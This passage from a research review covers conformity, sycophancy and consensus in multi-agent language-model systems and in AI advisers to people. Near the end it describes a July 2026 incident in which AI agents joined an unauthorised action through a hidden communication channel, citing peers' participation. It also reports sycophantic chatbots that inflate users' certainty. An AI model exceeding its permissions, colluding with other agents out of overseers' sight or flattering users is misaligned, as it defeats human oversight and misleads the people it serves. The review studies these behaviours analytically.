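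They then compared four model families before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The versions from before this training, called base models, yielded at least as often as the trained ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the Qwen family, when the jurors' arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages, the base model yielded on 92.0% of questions and the trained one on 37.9%. This suggests that preference training did not create the tendency to yield.

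The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, but other versions could still be true. A base model predicts how a text continues. After three confident arguments for option A and a line reporting that everyone agrees, "A" is a likely continuation, whether or not the model has any tendency to please. The trained model could yield just as often for a different reason. The comparison also covers all of assistant training, including imitation of written examples, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. Kumarappan and Mujoo cite a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues (2026) showing that preference training can amplify a tendency the base model already has. Results about peers on factual questions also don't establish where flattery of users comes from.

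The researchers used *activation patching* to find where in the model the jurors' pressure takes effect. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 in this case, and each layer updates lists of numbers that represent what the model has computed so far. The researchers ran the same question with and without the jurors' arguments. They then repeated the run with the arguments, but at one layer they replaced the numbers at the point where the model was about to answer with those from the run without the arguments. If this restored the right answer, the jurors' influence had already entered the replaced numbers by that layer.

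The jurors' arguments lowered the average probability of the right answer by 76 percentage points. Swapping at layers 10 to 12 recovered none of that loss, because later layers still had access to the arguments. Swapping recovered 29 points at layer 14, 67 at layer 16, and nearly all 76 from layer 18 on. (Success at late layers is unsurprising, since the model has little left to compute by then.) So the arguments affect the answer mainly between layers 14 and 18, through attention, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

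This shows where in the model the influence acts, but not how it works. A correct hint may well pass through the same layers, in which case blocking them would also block good advice. In a further test, the researchers reset the 100 internal features that the pressure had changed most. This lowered the probability of the jurors' wrong answer by 21.9 points but raised that of the right answer by only 3.5, and most of the difference went to the other wrong options. Those features therefore explain some of the model's shift towards the jurors' answer, but very little of the probability that the right answer lost under pressure.

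### What one dissenter can do

Kumarappan and Mujoo's most striking result concerns a remedy. They replaced one of the three wrong jurors with one that argued for the right answer:

| How the jurors' arguments reached the model | Three wrong jurors | Two wrong, one right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the user's message | 75.75% | 5.25% |
| As the model's own earlier messages | 97.75% | 24.50% |
| As the output of a software tool | 97.75% | 44.25% |

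The drops range from 54 to 73 percentage points. But the replacement both adds a right voice and removes a wrong one. Another experiment, with four jurors, helps to separate the two effects. With three wrong jurors and one right one, the model yielded on 12.75% of questions when the arguments came in the user's message and on 60.25% when they appeared as the model's own messages. Adding a right juror to three wrong ones therefore still seems to help a great deal, though much less in the second format. The comparison with three unopposed wrong jurors is rough because the two experiments used different sets of jurors.

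A dissenter also makes it false to say that the jurors all agree, and that statement alone makes the model yield more often. When three unnamed jurors all argued for the wrong answer, the model yielded on 35.75% of questions without a line reporting their agreement and on 81.00% with it. A developer could leave such lines out of the agents' prompts without any drawback, whether or not there is a dissenter.

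A dissenter that stated the right answer without giving reasons achieved 80 to 90% of the full effect, so the model was responding mainly to which answer had support. The design is hard to use in practice because the researchers knew the right answer and gave it to the dissenter. An agent told to always disagree would sometimes defend a wrong answer against a correct majority. The main experiments don't measure how much harm that would do, and they used only questions the subject model already knew the answer to.

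Findings from other studies conflict on whether an ally helps. Soffer and colleagues found no benefit from an ally in the majority's own group, and they cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that one correct ally increased conformity in most of the models tested. They also cite Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), who found that even a few correct answers among the peers reduced conformity on visual tasks. Differences in design could explain the conflict. Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter was one of three or four voices and faced a model that otherwise yielded most of the time. Soffer's ally faced a larger majority, and the models followed an unlabelled majority in only 13.3% of trials, so there was far less yielding to prevent.

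Instructions worked less well than a dissenter. The best of five defensive system prompts cut yielding by 65 points against the kind of pressure it was designed to counter, by 28 points against a bare assertion from the jury, and by 14 points when there was no jury. It had almost no effect when the researchers removed the words "The correct answer is (" from the end of the prompt.

### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

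In a standard debate prompt, an agent reads its own last reply under one heading and its peers' replies under another. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured the effect of these headings by extending the model from their earlier work on debate as a martingale. In that model, an agent adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it sees that answer. For example, an agent might start with a weight of 7 on its own answer and 3 on its peer's. If both replies count equally, the weights become 8 and 4, and the agent keeps its answer two times out of three. If the peer's reply counts five times as much as its own, the weights become 8 and 8, and the agent is as likely to switch as to stay.

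Two agents running the same model have equally good answers on average, so when they disagree, each should adopt its peer's answer about as often as it keeps its own. In practice, the gap between the two rates was often large. When two Qwen2.5-32B agents disagreed on medical exam questions, an agent adopted its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Choi's team then removed the headings that showed whose reply was whose and put the two replies in random order. With these changes, the agent chose its peer's answer 51.2% of the time and its own 48.8%. Across five models and four tests, the headings shifted choices toward the peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases and toward the agent's own in two.

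The remedy adds no messages or training, and it was fairly selective. Among the same Qwen agents, it cut the rate of switching from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but cut the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a peer's right one by only 14.9%.

Even so, overall accuracy hardly changed in the three models for which Choi and colleagues report it. They expected this, since removing headings adds no evidence. Disagreements between a right and a wrong agent may also be too rare, or too often outvoted, to affect overall accuracy much. Removing headings therefore makes debate fairer, but this result doesn't show that debate is better than an independent vote.

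Hiding agents' names is different from hiding which messages are a model's own. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, the model yielded slightly more often to unnamed jurors (81.00%) than to named ones (75.75%). It yielded far more often (97.75%) when the wrong arguments appeared to be its own earlier messages, whereas Choi's agents usually undervalued their own earlier replies. The format may explain the difference, because Choi's agents read their replies as quotations inside a new prompt. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will generally favor or discount its own earlier messages.

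Anonymity could also prevent a group from knowing which agent is its expert. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving agents different personas. Hiding identities reduced conformity to a "doctor" and to a general "assistant" by one third in both cases. But both personas ran on the same model and were about equally accurate on the medical questions, so the group had no real expert to identify.

### Controlling who speaks first

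In some systems, agents take turns, and each reads everything written so far. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had one strong model debate two copies of a weaker one for four rounds. They tested ten combinations of Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models on four sets of difficult questions. When the two sides had different answers working alone and the group chose one of them, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

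Xu and colleagues call this first-speaker bias, but the strong agent's place in the speaking order also changes the majority it faces. When it speaks last, the two weak agents have already read each other's answers and may agree. Testing an order with the strong agent in the middle would have helped separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

A developer who knows which model is stronger can change the order without extra computation. Both orders beat the strong model's single answer (62.3%), but each used twelve replies, four from each of three agents, and Xu and colleagues didn't compare them with a vote among twelve independent answers.

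Order effects also depend on the format and the type of question. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Xu's team, found that when agents answer simultaneously and then read one another's replies in a list, the later replies have more influence. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. The first speaker shifted everyone's attitudes in the early rounds, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. Running such a debate for longer may therefore reduce order effects as much as changing the speaking order does.

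### Changing the prompts, the starting points or the model's internal state

Weng and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt. They measured independence as the share of a model's correct answers that it kept both when its peers had previously been reliable and when they had been unreliable. One change, replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with a description of an independent thinker, raised this share from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2 72B. However, it also made both models less likely to accept correct answers from their peers.

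Asking the model to double-check its answer worked much better for Llama, raising the share to 68.5%. It backfired for Qwen in one condition, where previously reliable peers were wrong. Qwen then abandoned 45.0% of its right answers with double-checking, compared with 30.5% without it. A model that double-checks can reconsider its peers' unanimous disagreement as well as the question itself. Testing double-checking without peers would show how much of Llama's gain came from the extra thinking.

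CONSENSAGENT, which Pitre and colleagues introduced in 2025, refines the agents' prompts during the debate to discourage them from echoing one another. This takes extra model calls, and a clearer prompt might help a single agent just as much. Researchers therefore need to test the refined prompts on a single agent before attributing any improvement to the discussion.

DynaDebate intervenes earlier by giving the agents different lines of reasoning to start from. In theory this should directly reduce correlated errors, though a similar attempt with voters in competition mathematics failed, as the section on theory described. The decisive comparison is with a vote among agents that follow those different lines of reasoning without communicating. If the vote does equally well, the benefit came from the variety of reasoning rather than the debate.

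MoLaCE, Kim and Torr's method for handling leading questions, imitates a debate inside one model by shifting the model's internal state by different amounts and combining the resulting answers. The shifted versions exchange no messages, so none can give in to another, and no computation is spent on reading messages. But all the versions share the same underlying knowledge, so combining them can correct a slant from the question's wording more easily than a false belief. The alternative that takes the least effort is to ask the unmodified model a neutrally worded question, and MoLaCE's need for access to the model's internals is justified only if it works better than that.

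### Agents that hold on to their own mistakes

Agents can also resist their peers too much. When two Mistral-7B agents disagreed on school word problems in Choi's experiment, an agent kept its own answer 53.5% of the time and adopted its peer's 23.3% of the time. In Weng's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned only 35.3% of its right answers when six peers without a track record were wrong, but 91.2% when previously unreliable peers agreed with it. Qwen2 7B abandoned only 27.5% of its right answers when unreliable peers agreed with it, but it accepted almost any unanimous answer, right or wrong. An instruction to be more sceptical might therefore help Qwen and harm Llama.

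A model's stubbornness can vary with the debate format. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that GPT tended to hold its position when the agents gave their verdicts simultaneously, but conformed when they took turns. Debates between Claude and GPT ended in agreement after one round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, and 40% of the time when GPT did. A setting that works in one format may therefore not work in another.

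There is also a mathematical reason why no single setting works. Suppose a strong agent is right 70% of the time and a weak one 40%, and their errors are independent. Only the strong agent is right on 42% of questions, and only the weak one on 12%. Let each agent adopt the other's answer in a share *s* of these cases, regardless of who is right. The strong agent's accuracy becomes 70 − 30*s* percent and the weak agent's 40 + 30*s* percent. Their average is 55% for every value of *s*, so making both more stubborn or more yielding does not change it. The average depends instead on whether they yield more readily to right answers than to wrong ones. Even then, the strong agent gains from listening only if it accepts right corrections more than 3.5 times as readily as wrong ones, because it meets wrong ones 3.5 times as often.

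Xu and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. With the strong agent speaking last, they gave either side instructions to be more or less agreeable:

| Instructions | How often the strong agent's answer won | Group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong agent more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weak agents less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
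| Weak agents more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |

Telling the strong agent to be less agreeable raised accuracy, while telling the weak agents the same thing lowered it. This result is more informative than the earlier trials of agreeable and combative personas because the researchers knew in advance which agent was better. But knowing that isn't enough to get the highest accuracy. In the group in the last row, the strong agent's answer won most often, yet accuracy was lower than when the weak agents had no instructions, presumably because the weak agents were sometimes right and gave up too soon.

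## Studies of group behaviour: opinions, divided facts and large populations

Experiments with scripted peers isolate why one agent yields, but in a real group every agent can influence every other. Researchers have therefore also let whole groups interact and recorded the outcomes. Some of these groups discuss opinions, some have to combine facts divided among their members, and some are far larger than any debating panel.

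### Disagreement that leaves answers unchanged

The agents in Qian's committees argued or agreed as instructed but seldom changed their answers, the clearest case of a discussion that looks more eventful than it is. Each agent first chose an option and wrote a paragraph defending it. In the two-agent debates, the agents then took turns replying to each other, for four replies in total. With each reply, an agent also recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now favoured, but the other agent saw only the reply. Agents received either a friendly instruction, to look for common ground, or a hostile one, to test every position and agree only for a substantive reason.

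| Two-agent committees | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, hostile | Qualified disagreement, hostile | Option changed since previous reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models, in pairs | 81.0% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, in pairs | 70.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% | 4.8% |

Committees of three reported similar levels of agreement. Mixed pairs voiced more than three times as much qualified disagreement as same-model pairs under hostile instructions, but switched options about as rarely.

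This is why staged and effective disagreement need to be measured separately. Disagreement is staged if agents voice it on instruction and it doesn't change their answers. It is effective if it makes an agent revise its answer, or at least its reasons. In these committees, the recorded options don't show that the hostile mixed pairs were the most independent thinkers, although anyone judging by the transcripts would conclude that they were.

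A peer's argument had some effect on how Qwen rated its own reasons. Qian had Qwen rate its earlier paragraph from 1 to 7, once after reading its peer's argument and once after neutral filler of the same length. When both agents leaned towards disagreement, the average rating was 5.81 after the argument, compared with 6.74 after the filler. Inkling's rating hardly changed.

The low rate of change is also hard to interpret, because it includes committees whose members already agreed. In one debate, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both completely rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under a hostile instruction, Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons, and Inkling dropped the argument that university is a right, but neither had a reason to change its option. A rate for only those pairs that started with different options would measure persuasion better.

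Ordering one agent to dissent changed the tone of the other agent's replies but had little effect on how often it changed its option. In 300 cases with mixed pairs, Qian privately told one agent to oppose the message it was answering. Strong agreement in the other agent's replies fell from 50.0% to 6.3%. That agent changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the same debates ran without the order.

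The stability may come partly from the act of answering. Before Qwen stated an answer, it assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it would later choose. Once its answer was in its context, that probability was 93.0%. Having agents state their answers before a discussion protects their independence, but it may also make the discussion less effective.

When a peer pushed back and an agent then reported strong agreement, the agent switched options every time in same-model and same-family pairs and 55% of the time in mixed pairs, though each type of pair had at most 20 such cases. In one case, the peer had pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the agent had overlooked. Qian concludes that designers should give agents different information instead of relying on different models or tones.

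### Partisans who drift towards the model's own view

A panel of personas depends on each agent keeping its assigned view, which was already in doubt in 2024. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration between agents playing Republicans and Democrats. The agents rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round, without seeing one another's ratings. A third agent was described only as "an American", so its ratings stood in for the model's own leaning.

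The third agent kept its position and the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. They moved the same way when the researchers left the third agent out, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Pairs of Republican agents became more moderate as they talked, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme.

Compromise could explain why two opposing partisans meet in the middle, but not why two Republicans would both moderate. Taubenfeld and colleagues also changed Mistral 7B's leaning by training it on 2,000 answers it had given while playing a partisan. In later debates the agents drifted towards the new leaning, which is good evidence that the drift comes from the underlying model.

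The models were GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, and newer ones may stay in role for longer. The result is compatible with Qian's. Qian's agents had no political role and started from their model's own view, so they could not drift towards it. For a panel, it is safest to collect each persona's statement before the personas read one another's.

### Facts that no agent holds alone

Qian's advice to divide the information raises a problem that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied in the 1980s. They devised the *hidden profile*, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour one option, but all the facts together favour another.

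Suppose four interviewers must hire either Ana or Ben, and every strength counts equally. All four know Ben's three strengths. Ana has five strengths, but the interviewers all know about only one of them, and each of them alone knows one of the other four. Each interviewer therefore knows of three strengths for Ben and two for Ana. If they vote before they meet, all four choose Ben, although Ana is the stronger candidate by five strengths to three.

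If one interviewer mentions a private fact, the other three see a tie and the speaker still prefers Ben. After two have spoken, the two who kept quiet prefer Ana and the two speakers see a tie. Everyone prefers Ana only after three have spoken. An independent vote, which was hard for debate to beat on exam questions, fails here because no voter has the decisive evidence, so the group has to talk.

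People are often bad at pooling facts that are divided among a group. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that such groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on private ones. They were also less likely to find the right option than groups whose members all had the full information. *Consilience* adds that groups of language models show many of the same failures on HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks with divided facts.

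Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind on the company's Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing and buying property, then voted for one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted an episode as a success if the better option won a majority.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36%. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Each model was tested in 400 episodes, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is too large to be due to chance.

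The single agent's near-perfect score shows that the models could weigh the evidence, so the groups must have scored lower because they divided the facts and discussed them. This is a reason not to split documents among four assistants when one could be given all of them.

This doesn't show that discussion made matters worse. The right comparison is with the agents' vote before they talked, which should nearly always be wrong in a well-built hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) accordingly uses tasks that one agent can solve when given all the facts, but that agents rarely solve before discussion. Since the starting score is close to zero, even 17% could be an improvement. The low scores also aren't clearly worse than guessing. If four agents tossed coins, a majority would pick the better option only 5 times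 in 16, or 31%, because a 2–2 tie counts as a failure.

The scores also don't identify the cause. An agent may never mention its private fact, perhaps because it treats the fact as something the others already have. Or it may mention the fact and then drop it when the others seem to agree. Only the second failure resembles groupthink. Anthropic notes that both occur in human groups but gives no figures for how often each occurred among its agents.

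A modest difference in how often agents share private facts could produce a large difference in scores. In the hiring example, at least three of the four interviewers must mention their private facts for everyone to prefer Ana. If each does so 40% of the time, independently of the others, that happens in 18% of meetings, compared with 82% if each does so 80% of the time. So the weaker models may not be four or five times worse at sharing. Requiring every agent to list its facts before anyone states a preference might recover much of the loss, though it would help less if the agents hear the facts but don't believe them.

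Agents can also go wrong by believing every report they receive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from the contradictions. Newer models did better at this. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on a route-finding task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

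Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would help against the liar but hurt in the hiring task, where only one agent has the decisive fact. Similarly, no single level of stubbornness was right for debating agents. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can get better at choosing which source to trust without becoming more or less trusting overall.

### The same choice without any discussion

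Agents can also agree without influencing one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment and asked them to build a game, 18 created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents could each build anything impressive, over half chose a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

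Anthropic lists these under failures from conformity, but agents that start together and pick the same name have no majority to follow. They have the same model and nearly the same prompt. Correlated errors of this kind are harmless unless the shared choice is a bad one. In one experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million jobs they submitted.

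When agents independently make the same choice, an observer who sees only their final answers would easily mistake the agreement for conformity. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to record each agent's choice before it has contact with the others. Hiding peers' answers can prevent conformity, but it does not change a choice that every agent would have made alone.

Communication alone didn't fix the problem, since the agents with similar building projects could communicate and still ran into similar failures. A search for software security flaws went better. In that search, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21.

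That comparison gives the group an advantage, because it used 27 million tokens to the independent agents' 6.5 million and could search anywhere in the code. In the parts that the independent agents had to search, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so organising copies of the same model differently led them to find different flaws.

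### Majority force

At the opposite extreme, agents know only what the others have chosen. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this case in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; revised version published in *Science Advances*, 2026). They gave each agent one of two meaningless labels, such as "k" or "z", starting with an even split. Then they picked one agent at a time at random, showed it a list of all the others with their labels, and asked which label it wanted to support. They did not tell the agents to agree.

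The researchers describe the state of a group by its margin, *m*, which is the number of agents on one side minus the number on the other, divided by the size of the group. For nine of ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the chance that an agent chose the first label closely followed

P = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. Only β differs from model to model, and the exception to the formula was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

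If 30 of 50 agents support k and 20 support z, *m* is 0.2. The next agent then chooses k 50% of the time with a majority force of 0, 60% with a force of 1, and 77% with a force of 3. The 60% rate is the same as if the agent copied a random peer. When the force is above 1, agents overreact to a small lead, and the lead tends to grow.

A growing lead isn't enough to make the group unanimous, because a few agents will keep choosing the minority label. In a group that is already unanimous, each agent has a chance of roughly *e*^(−2β) of switching to the other label when its turn comes. With N agents, the expected number that switch is N times this chance, which falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. That threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

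Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakens as the group grows. Above a critical size, the force falls below the required level and the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the required level with 1,000 agents, the largest group they analysed. When they let a group of 150 Llama agents split by opinion whenever it disagreed, it kept dividing until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

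A debating panel of three to ten agents is at or below the bottom of this range, where agreement is easiest for most models. Unanimity in a small panel is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, since agents can also agree unanimously on a meaningless letter.

These results don't measure gullibility. ScienceAlert lists what the experiment left out, including a correct answer, memory, rewards and unequal information. Agents also weren't shown their own current label, so they had no position to give up. When the labels were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that they didn't reliably follow even a unanimous group. Qian's agents, which had reasons and an answer of their own on record, barely changed position, so majority force may mostly describe what agents do when they have no view.

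Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports two follow-up preprints suggesting that the same mechanism can also lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

### How a small bias can take over a group

On most real questions, a model leans slightly one way, which places them between a meaningless label and a settled opinion. Maya Okawa's 2026 paper *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* adds such a leaning to a similar equation. Peer influence grows with each agent's tendency to conform and with the number of peers it sees, and shrinks as the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, goes up. The paper predicts a sudden change once this combined influence passes 1.

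Suppose a shared bias makes each agent 52.5% likely to choose an option on its own. If peer influence is 0.5, repeated rounds raise that to about 55%, where it levels off. If peer influence is 1.5, about 90% of agents choose the option by the seventh round. Real groups are small, so chance makes the shift between these two outcomes gradual as influence increases, rather than abrupt at a threshold.

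Okawa tested this on choices between two letters and on tasks that agents had to assign to a man or a woman. At low temperatures, weak biases grew within a few rounds until nearly all the agents agreed. She then had groups of six or ten agents pick stocks or judge which of two AI-written replies was better. Stock-pickers running GPT-4.1 Nano came to favour American companies, and judges running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 came to favour replies by their own model. At low temperatures, these preferences took hold in one or two rounds and made the decisions worse.

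Conformity may not fully explain the agreement. At a low temperature, copies of one model give nearly the same answer whether or not they see one another. Testing a group that answers repeatedly without contact would show how much of the agreement comes from this. Okawa's own estimates for the task with men's and women's names also show conformity below zero for GPT models, meaning that these models tended to move away from their peers, so it is hard to see how conformity would drive a group of GPT agents to consensus.

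Mixing models made groups less sensitive to the bias Okawa had introduced. In groups of three, the final margin ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on that bias, when all agents ran one model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 when they ran GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. Mixing temperatures within a group also reduced bias and improved decisions in the stock-picking and judging tasks. Noise keeps a group from settling on an option early, but it doesn't make any agent examine the alternatives. On exam questions it can lower accuracy, as it did for Qwen's self-correcting agents.

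The two models differ on the effect of group size. In Okawa's equation, every additional visible peer adds to the pressure, so larger groups should settle more firmly. But De Marzo and colleagues measured a pull that weakens in larger groups. The difference may only reflect the sizes studied, since Okawa's groups had about a dozen agents at most and De Marzo's had 10 to 1,000.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could magnify a bias that individual agents had, create one that none of them had, or overturn their preferences. These effects did not change in proportion to the number of agents. A release from City St George's, the university of two of the researchers, concludes that testing one group size is not enough. It also explains that "bias" here means a gap between what agents prefer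 individually and what the group settles on in a minimal coordination task, so the group's choice need not be harmful or wrong.

### An incident outside the experiments

In July 2026, many AI agents joined an unauthorised action that other agents had begun, and at least one gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, explains why this is hard to interpret. Agents were unlikely to find the others' communication channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway. The developer believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent had taught them to defer to others. The channel also carried useful technical information, which gave agents a reason to join unrelated to agreement. To establish groupthink, investigators would need to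 know what the same agents would have done without contact, and whether they had considered stopping.

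## Experiments on people: accuracy and confidence with one AI adviser or several

Experiments on agents alone can't establish whether users benefit, so researchers have to give people one or more AI advisers and record their decisions. Studies with people measure one or more of accuracy, confidence, and calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Summaries often merge these outcomes.

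Suppose a group of people are right 60% of the time and 70% confident on average. After talking to an adviser, they are right 65% of the time and 85% confident. Their accuracy has improved, but their calibration is worse, because the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 10 points to 20. A different adviser might leave their accuracy at 60% but lower their confidence to 60%, giving them a more realistic idea of how often they are wrong.

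### What one agreeable assistant does to its user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version of this chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

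People who received sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Neither a warmer style nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these effects.

Those percentages compare a sycophantic reply with a critical one. Every participant got advice, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. The live chat was about real quarrels, which have no known correct answer, so someone who felt more in the right afterwards may actually have been right. That experiment therefore shows that the replies affected people's conviction, but it can't show whether they affected accuracy.

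Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

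The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's ratings of their own intelligence and empathy relative to the average person, though a brief chat is unlikely to have improved either. This is a better example of overconfidence than certainty about a political attitude, which can't be checked for calibration because there is no correct attitude to compare it with.

Both studies suggest that the harm comes largely from what the assistant leaves out. Rathje and colleagues attributed the effects on extremity and certainty to a one-sided selection of facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversations to validation. In an exploratory analysis in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. If omission is the cause, making an assistant less flattering won't help much unless the assistant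 also presents the missing side.

### How true examples can mislead

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that an assistant can mislead its user without saying anything false. The study used a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. A natural guess is "even numbers that go up by two", but the actual rule in this version was "any three even numbers". If the assistant offers 8-10-12 as another example, the sequence fits both rules, so the user has no reason to drop the guess and feels that it has been confirmed.

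Suppose the user considers only these two rules and thinks them equally likely, and that one in five sequences that satisfy the broad rule goes up by two. A sequence that goes up by two is then five times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. After one such example, the user's confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 83%, and after two it reaches 96%. The real share is smaller than one in five, which would make the user's confidence rise faster.

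The user's arithmetic is correct, but the user wrongly assumes that the assistant chose its examples without regard to the guess. If the assistant had drawn two sequences at random from those that fit the true rule, there would have been a 96% chance that at least one of them contradicted the guess.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such an assistant doesn't move people towards the truth on average. In this example, half of the users guess the broad rule and receive examples drawn from it, most of which rule out the narrow one. The average belief in the narrow rule therefore stays at 50%, whichever rule is true. This is the martingale property that Choi, Zhu and Li proved for debating agents. But individual users become more certain with each example, some of them about the wrong rule.

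In the experiment, 557 people worked on the puzzle with GPT-5.1. Over three rounds, they saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. What differed between the groups was how the assistant chose the later sequences, all of which were supposed to satisfy the true rule in the last three rows of the table:

| How the assistant chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
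| --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

With the ordinary assistant, 94% of people ended with a wrong rule and the group became more confident, so its calibration clearly worsened. Most people who saw random sequences also failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they knew they hadn't found the rule. In a fifth group, whose assistant had instructions to validate people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

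The last two rows of the table matter most for structured disagreement. People found the rule more often with an assistant that always contradicted their guesses than with the ordinary one, but not significantly more often than with one that always confirmed them. The success rate was highest with random sequences, which ignored the user's guesses. One possible reason is that an adviser whose job is to oppose the user still chooses evidence based on the user's opinion. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps", whereas 14-2-8 refutes both.

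The random group also had the highest dropout rate before the final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group). This may have inflated its results, though probably not by enough to explain a fivefold difference in discovery. The task is also unusually favourable to the theory, because the assistant was the only source of evidence.

### When an agreeable assistant still helps

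In most real decisions, people know something before they ask for advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested a much wider range of decisions with 1,510 American adults. Each person made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included dividing money with a stranger, investing savings, estimating a tax bill and updating a probability after new evidence. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

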